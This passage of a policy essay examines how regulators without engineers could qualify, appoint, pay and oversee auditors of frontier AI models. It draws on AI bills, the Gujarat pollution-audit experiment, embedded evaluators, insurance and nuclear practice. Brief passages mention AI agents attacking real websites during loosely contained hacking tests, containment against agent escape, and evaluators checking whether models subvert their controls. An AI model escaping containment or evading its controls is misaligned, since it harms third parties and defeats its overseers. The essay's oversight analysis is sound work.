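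According to CalMatters, the report would replace SB 813's voluntary recognition with licences that the state could revoke if an auditor lacked independence or technical expertise. The report's split between state standards and private test procedures resembles Hadfield and Clark's scheme. But both grounds for revocation concern what kind of organisation the auditor is, not how its clients' models turn out, so the state would still need a way to recognise expertise. From 7 December, legislators could introduce bills to carry out the recommendations.

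### Licences under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would combine approval of methods with a test based on results. Section 3(c) would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write the licensing rules. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would check that developers had fixed problems, and the technical qualifications of its staff and subcontractors.

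Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed reached an acceptable level of risk mitigation. No auditor can ensure that, because the developer decides whether to make the fixes. On a more generous reading, the Under Secretary would have to judge whether the applicant's methods were good enough to find the dangers, but even that would take considerable expertise in several fields.

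The bill sensibly requires the rules to provide for expert panels, each concerned with one or more catastrophic risks, to advise on issuing and revoking licences. A panel of biologists and evaluation specialists could meet a few times a year to review the biology part of each plan, which would cost far less than a government laboratory. However, the bill doesn't specify who would sit on the panels, and anyone with the right experience may have worked for an applicant or a developer. Officials could at least ask each member to write down the weakest point in every plan, and then raise those points with the applicant.

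The rules would also list findings that require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. Lawyers could make most of these findings: a misleading plan, a serious departure from the plan, a loss of independence, or a breach of the IVO's statutory duties. The other two, that new technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete or that models it verified have failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, would need technical judgement.

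That last test sounds like Hadfield and Clark's scheme, but officials couldn't measure it by counting accidents. Because the bill weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, a model with a tiny risk and large benefits would pass even if it later had a disastrous accident. A reckless developer, meanwhile, might avoid accidents for years. To show that an IVO had failed, somebody would have to reassess the model and reach a different conclusion, so in practice the licence would depend on that second assessment.

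The IVO would have a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the failure happened because the developer didn't carry it out. This is fair, since an auditor shouldn't lose its licence because a client ignored its advice, but it also encourages auditors to recommend everything they can think of. A report with 200 recommendations protects the auditor better than one with five, and an official without technical knowledge will struggle to find the most important ones. The rules could discourage this by requiring the IVO to rank its recommendations and say which ones should hold up a release.

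Compulsory revocation could also backfire if only two or three IVOs are licensed. Revoking one licence might leave a large developer without an auditor, so officials would be under pressure not to make the finding that triggers revocation. They could more easily place a weak auditor under temporary supervision or ban it from taking new clients.

### When the developer judges the auditor

Some rules require a qualified auditor without having a public body decide who is qualified. Under the FRONTIER Act, annual compliance auditors would need "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but they would not need a licence. The developer would choose the auditor and so make the first judgement of its competence. Illinois takes much the same approach.

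The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more specific criteria. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories are expected to use independent external evaluators as well as their own, with some exceptions. These evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are evaluating, and skill and experience in evaluating models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect confidential business information.

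The Code ties expertise to the particular risk, so a firm that is good at cyber tests but knows no biology would not qualify to evaluate biological risks. Again, though, the developer applies the criteria. The Code also excuses a company that has searched early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, and it gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a suitable search. The company then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is hard to avoid while evaluators are scarce. But a developer that doesn't want to be examined has little reason to search hard, so a regulator should ask to see the applications the developer turned down.

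| Rule | Who decides whether an auditor qualifies | What the auditor has to show | How it can lose its status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | No one checks before registration | Required information and a standard operating procedure | Removal after a violation |
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Risk expertise, technical staff, independence | Suspension or termination |
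| FRONTIER Act, IVOs | Under Secretary, with advice from expert panels | Independence from the industry and an adequate plan | Compulsory revocation on listed grounds |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditors | Developer | Competence and no financial interest in the developer | No licence to lose |
| EU Code, external evaluators | Developer | Expertise in the risk, evaluation skill, information security | No licence to lose |

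The FRONTIER Act's panels are the most useful feature in this table for a regulator with no engineers. California could adopt them and keep its register, because SB 813 already lets the agency consult outside experts.

### Accountants and evaluators

Strict criteria help only if some auditors can meet them. The large accounting firms already know how to audit, and they are far larger than the organisations that specialise in testing frontier models. Deloitte reported revenue of $70.5 billion for its 2025 financial year. METR, which tests frontier models, announced in October 2024 that it had secured about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, announced $80 million from investors in September 2025. Both funding figures are more than a year old, and the sector has probably grown since, but it would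 have to grow enormously to approach Deloitte's size.

Few organisations have both kinds of knowledge. An accounting firm may accept a benchmark score without realising that the questions were in the model's training data. An evaluation group may run an excellent test but fail to record which version of the model it tested, which makes the result useless in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology also recommends in its guidelines that audits examine the incentives inside a company, according to Jefferson Public Radio, and that takes another set of skills.

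Subcontracting can bring these skills together. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO hand parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to meet the same duties on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The IVO would remain responsible for the whole report, so the regulator could hold a single organisation to account. But if an accounting firm leads and hires a laboratory to test the model, the partner who signs the report may be no better able to judge the laboratory's work than the regulator is. The regulator should therefore have the laboratory sign the technical findings separately. For tests of dangerous abilities, the evaluation group should usually lead and hire accountants to help with the records.

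Evaluators can also check each other. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. They suggested that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. If two groups reach different conclusions about the same model, an official can see that the disagreement needs explaining, but not which group is right.

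There may be too few evaluators for several groups to audit each model. If a regulator makes every kind of audit compulsory at once, it will probably get many new firms that look more qualified than they are. It could start with compliance audits, which accountants can do with some technical help, and require deep model tests only as teams pass an exam in which they must find planted flaws. In the meantime, it should publish how many teams are qualified for each kind of test, so that legislators can see whether there are enough to meet their deadlines.

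### Can the auditor test safely?

Even a skilled, independent auditor can cause harm while testing a model. Jefferson Public Radio reported that AI agents attacked the websites of real businesses and governments in 2026 during tests of their hacking ability. In some incidents, a misconfigured outside test let a model reach a real company. One wrong network setting or internet address can turn a practice attack into a real one.

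The rules for auditors do not yet fully address this. AB 1405 requires competence in general terms but has no specific rule on keeping a model contained. SB 813 lists "lapses in cybersecurity" among the factors to consider when suspending an IVO, but does not include cybersecurity in the minimum criteria for becoming one. The agency can and should add cybersecurity to those criteria, because otherwise it may not examine an auditor's precautions until after an accident.

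The EU Code does require information security from the start, which helps prevent theft of a model's weights and leaks of confidential results. Containment, which means keeping a capable agent from escaping, is a different skill, and a firm with strong information security may have no experience of it. The FRONTIER Act's list of licensing rules doesn't mention containment either, although its clause allowing any other reasonably necessary rules would probably cover it.

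Sensible licensing would allow different auditors to do different tests. Any qualified firm could review documents or run multiple-choice questions. Only firms that had passed a containment inspection could test agents that have hacking tools. A government institute or a specialist security firm could inspect the test environment, starting with a harmless program that tries to reach the outside world. The regulator would then need answers to some plain questions: who confirmed that the target is a practice system, who is watching during the test, whether that person can stop it, and how soon the auditor will tell the regulator if something gets out.

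These requirements would make hacking tests more expensive and reduce the number of firms that can run them. They are still worth imposing, because an audit that breaks into a hospital's computers does harm even if its findings are correct.

### An auditor of auditors

A regulator that qualifies auditors still has to find out whether they keep doing good work. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) suggests an oversight board for AI auditors and draws on the example of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose auditors had approved the companies' accounts.

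The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets standards for their work, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits and read the working papers to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. In 2024, they found that the auditor did not have enough evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed. They pick many audits because they are riskier, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Somebody who had read only the signed opinions could not have told which ones lacked support.

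An AI version could read a finished audit's transcripts, rerun some of the tests and decide whether the evidence justified the conclusion. There are few frontier developers, so it could inspect every important audit instead of a sample. It could also run the planted-flaw exams and the containment inspections. A regulator without engineers could then act on an auditor's report, with both of them knowing that someone competent might check it.

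The board would need its own engineers, so the proposal still requires public expertise. But many regulators could share one group of experts, which is far more realistic than having every American state hire its own. A team of a few dozen might be enough at first, though that number is a guess. The PCAOB, which oversees the audits of thousands of companies, had a budget of about $400 million in 2025.

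Recruitment would be the hardest part. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and used contacts there to obtain confidential lists of the audits due for inspection. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI board would recruit from a much smaller profession, in which inspectors, auditors and developers' safety staff often know each other. It would need to strictly limit its staff from moving straight to a firm it had inspected, and pay them enough to accept those limits. Until such a board exists, a regulator could pay a government institute to reinspect two or three audits a year, chosen without warning after the auditors have signed them.

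## Who should appoint and pay the auditor?

A competent auditor can still write a lenient report, and an agency without engineers would struggle to tell it from a sound one. The developer can tell the difference because it knows its own model, and it has a reason to prefer the lenient report. If the developer also picks and pays the auditor, it can favor auditors who are lenient.

The best evidence on how much it matters who appoints and pays the auditor comes from a randomised experiment in India, where auditors became far more honest once the factories they audited no longer chose or paid them. Some of what worked there would be hard to copy for frontier AI.

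### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The state's rules for auditors were strict on paper. Every audit team needed members with degrees in relevant sciences and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

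None of this made the reports reliable, as the regulator, the auditors and the plants all admitted in interviews. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements. An official can spot such a low price without knowing any chemistry, and an AI regulator could make the same comparison. It should worry if a signed report cost a tenth of Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate.

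Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the system for some plants and not others. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

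- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

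Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the standard. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which made them look believable. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to make such a false report. On average, audits under the old rules understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary), and the new rules reduced that error by 50% to 70%.

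About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. So Gujarat's problem wasn't that it had certified the wrong people. A regulator that puts all its effort into choosing qualified auditors could easily have the same problem.

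The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Higher pay alone might not stop a plant from bribing its auditor. With repeat measurements alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because the plants would still choose them. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments themselves helped. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not hold in other sectors.

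### What carries over to AI

Central payment should work well for AI audits too. An agency can charge each developer a levy that goes into a fund, and use the fund to pay the auditor a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the findings. The fund should also cover the auditor's use of the model, because free access, such as OpenAI gave METR, is a form of payment.

Random assignment is harder for frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of teams may be able to test a frontier model for biological dangers, and a lottery could give that job to a team that knows only hacking. Preventing the developer from choosing its auditor probably matters more than making the choice random. A fixed term that the developer can't cut short would also help, because frontier auditors have so few possible clients. An auditor with two clients would lose half its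 work if one left, compared with a fifteenth for a Gujarat team with the maximum of 15 plants.

Paying auditors for accuracy would be risky for most AI findings. In Gujarat, the second team measured the same pollutant at the same place with the same method. Two competent teams can honestly disagree about how much a model would help a novice make a weapon, and if their pay depended on agreeing, both would learn to give the expected answer. Paying for accuracy could still work for questions with a definite answer, such as which version of a model customers are using. In one respect, AI findings are easier to check than factory emissions, because a saved copy of a model stays the same between tests, while emissions change from day to day.

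### Credit ratings before 2008

American credit-rating agencies are the best-known case of auditors paid by the companies whose products they judged. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate how safe each bundle was. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* reports that when an agency's analyst didn't think a bundle deserved the top rating, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had official recognition, much as licensed AI auditors would. But an agency that stayed strict lost business immediately, while the penalties for leniency came years later and were too small to threaten its survival.

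Payment wasn't the only problem, because many investors with their own money at stake also misjudged the housing market. Comparing agencies with different customers gives better evidence of how payment affects ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

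Reformers proposed assigning the rating agencies at random. Scholl thinks random assignment would defeat the purpose of a market in AI auditors, because auditors would no longer have to compete for clients by developing better tests. Losing that competition matters where customers want good tests and can recognise them. But an AI developer may not want a good test even if it can recognise one, and a regulator that wants good tests can't identify them without engineers. Competition for the developer's business would therefore mostly reward speed, low prices and leniency, so little would be lost by ending it. Once somebody can measure auditors' skill, the regulator could assign more work to the better ones.

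Current proposals mostly keep the rating agencies' arrangement. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically select and pay their own IVO under both the FRONTIER Act and Connecticut's pilot, in which the state may approve up to five. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the Act's audit requirement, though not the whole bill. Licensing limits which auditors a developer can hire, but the developer can still choose the most lenient licensed one.

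There are at least four ways to arrange appointment and payment:

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Expertise the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own auditor | Developer | Developer or the auditor's donors | None to set up, a great deal to notice leniency |
| Review ordered by the regulator | Regulator appoints, or approves the developer's choice | Developer | Enough to set the question and compare candidates |
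| Regulator's own experts | Regulator | Regulator | Enough to choose experts, direct them and use their findings |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Little to check that a policy exists, a lot to set the cover |

### The developer chooses and pays

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. According to the National Law Review, the accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and companies don't have to publish the reports. No agency supervises compliance, though the signatories accepted that it might make sense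 to turn these steps into law over time.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised them "employee-like access". Both companies have since started giving evaluators access, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic went first, on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

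SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

OpenAI began by publishing its own principles for assessors. One was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delaying publication is sensible for a weakness that hackers could exploit, but that is no reason to keep the finding from a regulator in the meantime.

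On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Of these, Apollo Research has the most detailed public terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

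METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's work is harder to call an audit, because its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

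Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they can talk to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that interviews are important because employees can tell an assessor what it is missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

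Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose credible assessors when no law forced it to, but thinks the terms fall short of what Altman promised. That seems right, given that the nonprofit METR has broad access at Anthropic but access to only a single training run at OpenAI. The developer set the limits in both cases, which shows how much an audit's independence depends on the contract.

### Who may talk to the evaluators

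At the start of October, between Altman's promise and the agreements, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job".

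Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denied sharing the company's intellectual property and said the stated reason for firing him was a pretext. The three fired employees warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues and that OpenAI might use them as an excuse to pull back from METR.

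OpenAI says an investigation found clear violations of its rules on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and repeated its commitment to outside assessors. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers. But OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't establish who is right. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR five weeks later, so the feared break between them didn't happen.

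A regulator can learn from this dispute without settling it. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee can break the rules while talking to an evaluator. But if the company alone decides what counts as a breach, cautious employees will tell the evaluator less than they know. A law could guarantee that employees may always speak to the auditor and bind the auditor to confidentiality. Lawyers could write and enforce such a rule without technical help.

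In its defense, this arrangement is the only one of the four already producing work inside frontier companies. Some of the evaluators also have their own funding. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can probably afford to lose a client. But it would still lose access to any company that stopped inviting it. Voluntary access can give an agency without engineers useful information, but it is a poor basis for a legal finding that a model is safe.

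### The regulator orders a review

Britain's "skilled person" reviews are a middle option. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority can require a firm to commission a report from an outside reviewer, often an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the report must cover. It can approve the firm's choice of reviewer, nominate one itself, or hire one directly and recover the cost from the firm.

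The FCA has recently used this power to order dozens of reviews a year, and each has cost from tens of thousands of pounds to several million. Even the larger bills would be small for a frontier developer, and a levy or fee can keep them off the agency's own budget.

The company under review still pays the reviewer, which may also hope to sell it consulting work afterwards, and this could make the reviewer lenient. Even so, such reviews can be harsh. One that the FCA ordered in 2014, and that the Royal Bank of Scotland paid for, found that the bank had widely mistreated struggling small businesses. Reviewers may be willing to be this critical because they want more work from the regulator, and going easy on one bank risks losing its approval to review others. Auditors in Gujarat had the opposite incentive, because being strict with one plant could lose them work at the others.

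That threat works only if the regulator can recognise a lenient review. The FCA's staff know what a well-run bank looks like, so they can choose between two proposed reviewers or send back a weak draft. A consumer agency reading its first report on a frontier model couldn't do the same. It would at least need a government AI institute or a panel of experts to draw up the list of reviewers and comment on the drafts. Section 166 is a good model for an agency with that help, because the rest of the work is issuing orders, reading contracts and checking for conflicts of interest.

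A British regulator usually orders a section 166 review because something about a firm has already worried it. An AI regulator should also order reviews on a schedule, because frontier developers are few and their worst failures might give no warning.

### The regulator appoints its own experts

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission more control. Its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the information a developer has supplied isn't enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or when the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

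The experts must have relevant expertise and be independent of every AI provider. Some can come from the Act's scientific panel, which has up to 60 members and can also alert the AI Office to a risk. The Act leaves the procedure for choosing and involving experts to implementing rules. If those rules are vague about the grounds for objecting to an expert, a developer will have far more opportunities to object.

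This arrangement separates the auditor from the developer more than the other three do, because the developer neither chooses the experts nor pays them. The main difficulty may be finding experts, since so many qualified evaluators have ties to developers that a strict independence rule can exclude most of them. The Commission could respond by distinguishing between kinds of ties. It should exclude a researcher who holds shares in the developer, but one who left a rival developer three years ago may be acceptable if the Commission discloses her past job and pairs her with someone who has no such history.

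The Commission would also have to direct the experts it appointed, and the AI Office has technical staff for that. An agency with only lawyers would struggle to tell experts what to look for, or to decide between two who disagreed. It could copy the Commission's access power and fines, but let a public institute choose and lead the team.

It is too early to say how well Article 92 works, because the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026. The article lets the Commission investigate but doesn't require a yearly audit, so most of the time the EU still relies on evaluators that developers choose.

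### Insurers with their own money at stake

To address the conflict of interest, LawAI instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, whose insurers would then have to assess the risk. A developer could shop around for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own capital. The insurer could hire the same evaluators that a developer might have hired, but they would then be working for a customer that wants to know about problems before it sells the policy.

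Insurers sometimes also pay for safety that their customers neglect. In another essay, LawAI gives the example of fire. A homeowner deciding how much to spend on fireproofing has no reason to count the protection it gives the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. An insurer that covered several AI developers might likewise find it worth funding better tests for all of them.

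But insurers may be no better than the regulator at seeing the danger. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which is mainly about companies that use AI, explains that insurers can't tell which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such things. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that several large insurers have asked for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, and that one called the technology too much of a "black box".

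Catastrophes make this worse. Suppose an accident causes $1 trillion of damage and the policy pays out at most $10 billion. The insurer then has reason to care about only 1% of the harm, and would charge the same premium if the likely damage were ten times larger.

One reply is to bring in more capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money in advance, earn regular payments from the developer, and can lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory public scheme that would charge developers above a computing threshold a fee for every training run, based on the run's risk, which independent experts would help model.

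Both ideas deal with part of the problem, but they bring back the need for expertise. Somebody has to define the disaster that triggers the bond, or decide that one training run is twice as dangerous as another. A public scheme would need more technical judgement from government than a section 166 review does. Compulsory private insurance would need less, because officials could check that a policy exists, but they would still have to set the minimum cover and make sure that the policy doesn't exclude the risks the law is meant to address.

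For now, insurance looks most useful for ordinary, frequent harms, where insurers would learn from claims which precautions work. It shouldn't replace an audit for biological weapons or loss of control, because the first large claim could come too late for anyone to learn from it.

### Terms an agency can set now

An agency without engineers could combine the power to order reviews with a central fund like Gujarat's. A government institute would appoint the auditor for a fixed term, and a levy on developers would cover the auditor's fees. The developer could object to a particular auditor, but only in writing and for a stated reason, such as the auditor's work for a competitor or its poor security. Lawyers can judge most such objections.

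Many agencies will start with less power over the appointment, because their laws let the developer choose the auditor. Officials in Illinois, for example, could still ask each developer for its contract with the auditor. They would check whether the fee depends on the result, whether the developer can end the contract early or approve the report before its release, and whether the auditor sells the developer other work. If the developer dropped an earlier auditor halfway through the work, the agency should speak to that auditor before reading the replacement's report.

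## How much expertise must the regulator keep?

Officials can check an auditor's contract without knowing any machine learning, but they need some technical knowledge to judge whether to believe the auditor's report. Nuclear regulators have faced this problem for decades. Few can employ specialists in every field they need, from metallurgy to earthquakes, so they buy in a lot of technical work and keep enough expertise in-house to judge it. By that standard, an agency needs some technical staff before it delegates an audit, though far fewer than a testing laboratory would need.

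### The intelligent customer

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes safety standards for national nuclear regulators. In a 2018 guide to organising and staffing them, it asks each regulator to be an "intelligent customer" of outside experts. The regulator should know enough to recognise a problem, decide whether it calls for outside help, supervise the experts, and understand and use their advice. It should have adequate competence in all its core functions, including rule-making, inspection and enforcement, and it shouldn't delegate responsibility for any of them.

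A regulator can meet this standard without being able to do the experts' work. Someone who can't design a reactor can still ask why a safety calculation leaves out flooding, if she has read enough of these calculations to expect them to cover it.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the same principle to nuclear companies that use contractors. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) states that decisions about contractors contributed directly to the explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005 and on Deepwater Horizon in 2010. An AI developer that hires outside laboratories to test its models needs the same competence as its regulator.

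The nuclear principle applies imperfectly to AI audits because a nuclear regulator hires its own experts, whereas under most of the AI laws and bills the developer hires the auditor. The regulator is therefore not the auditor's customer, and it can act like one only if the law lets it set the question, see the evidence and demand answers from the auditor.

### Organisations that work for the regulator

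Many nuclear regulators get regular help from a technical support organisation, which maintains expertise in nuclear safety over the long term for the regulator to use. The IAEA's *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions* describes two arrangements. In the United States, Canada and Japan, the organisation is a unit inside the regulator, so the regulator can use the unit's staff without a tender or contract. In Belgium, Germany and South Korea, among others, it is a separate body with a formal agreement to serve the regulator. France had a separate body until January 2025, when it merged that body with its nuclear regulator.

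Separate organisations typically do their own research, which costs more but keeps their experts up to date and trains new ones. The IAEA also wants the regulator to limit its own control over such an organisation, so that the experts can reach a definite answer even if the regulator would have preferred a different one. The experts give advice but take no part in the final decision, for which the regulator remains responsible.

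The UK AI Security Institute looks a little like these separate organisations, but it has no duty to serve a regulator. A legislature could create that duty by requiring a government AI institute to answer the regulator's technical questions within a fixed time and funding the staff to do so. Without such a duty, the regulator depends on the goodwill of people who have other work.

### The work that remains after delegation

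An agency that delegates an audit still has to specify it, check the auditor, read the report, challenge it where necessary and act on it.

| Task | What officials have to do | Skill they need |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the audit | Set the question, evidence, access and deadline | Knowing what a test can and can't establish |
| Check the auditor | Confirm who did the work, look for conflicts of interest, review progress | Investigation and contract law, with help from someone who has run an evaluation |
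| Read the report | Compare the conclusion with the evidence and notice what is missing | Basic statistics and familiarity with evaluation methods |
| Challenge it | Suggest other explanations, ask for more tests, find a second opinion | Practical machine-learning experience, plus a specialist in the risk |
| Act on it | Choose a response that fits the finding and its uncertainty | Law, and judgement about risk |

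While the experts are working, the IAEA advises the regulator to divide a long job into stages and talk to them regularly without steering them towards a result. The regulator should supervise their dealings with the company, because the company might mistake an expert's remark for an official order. It should also record how it handled disagreements between experts. Such a record would be very useful to an AI regulator if a developer later sued.

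Challenging a report is the hardest of these tasks for lawyers. Suppose an auditor reports that a model failed 35 of 40 simulated hacking tasks. An engineer would want to know how many failures came from a broken tool or a time limit, because a model that ran out of time might succeed with an extra hour. She might read ten of the transcripts and find that the model was close to succeeding in six. A lawyer could read the same transcripts but probably wouldn't know to check them.

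Outsiders can help most with specifying the audit. A government institute can write one template for biological risk and another for cyber risk, and every agency can use them. It is much harder to prepare for a strange result in a particular report.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had far more expertise than any new AI agency will have, and it still lost track of a dangerous system. Stein and colleagues count about 1,800 public employees working on auditing American aviation, at least 70% of them technical specialists.

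The FAA has long delegated certification work to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees belonged to a unit that could approve designs on the FAA's behalf under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. The FAA had delegated about a third of the 737 MAX certification plans to this unit early in the programme, and nearly nine-tenths by late 2016.

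The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS took its readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*.

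Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later modified it to work at low speeds too. In doing so, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, from 0.6 degrees at a time to 2.5. This turned a "relatively benign system" into a "much more aggressive" one, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

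The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea after a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but left the MAX in service. In an analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if nobody fixed the problem. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in very similar circumstances, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

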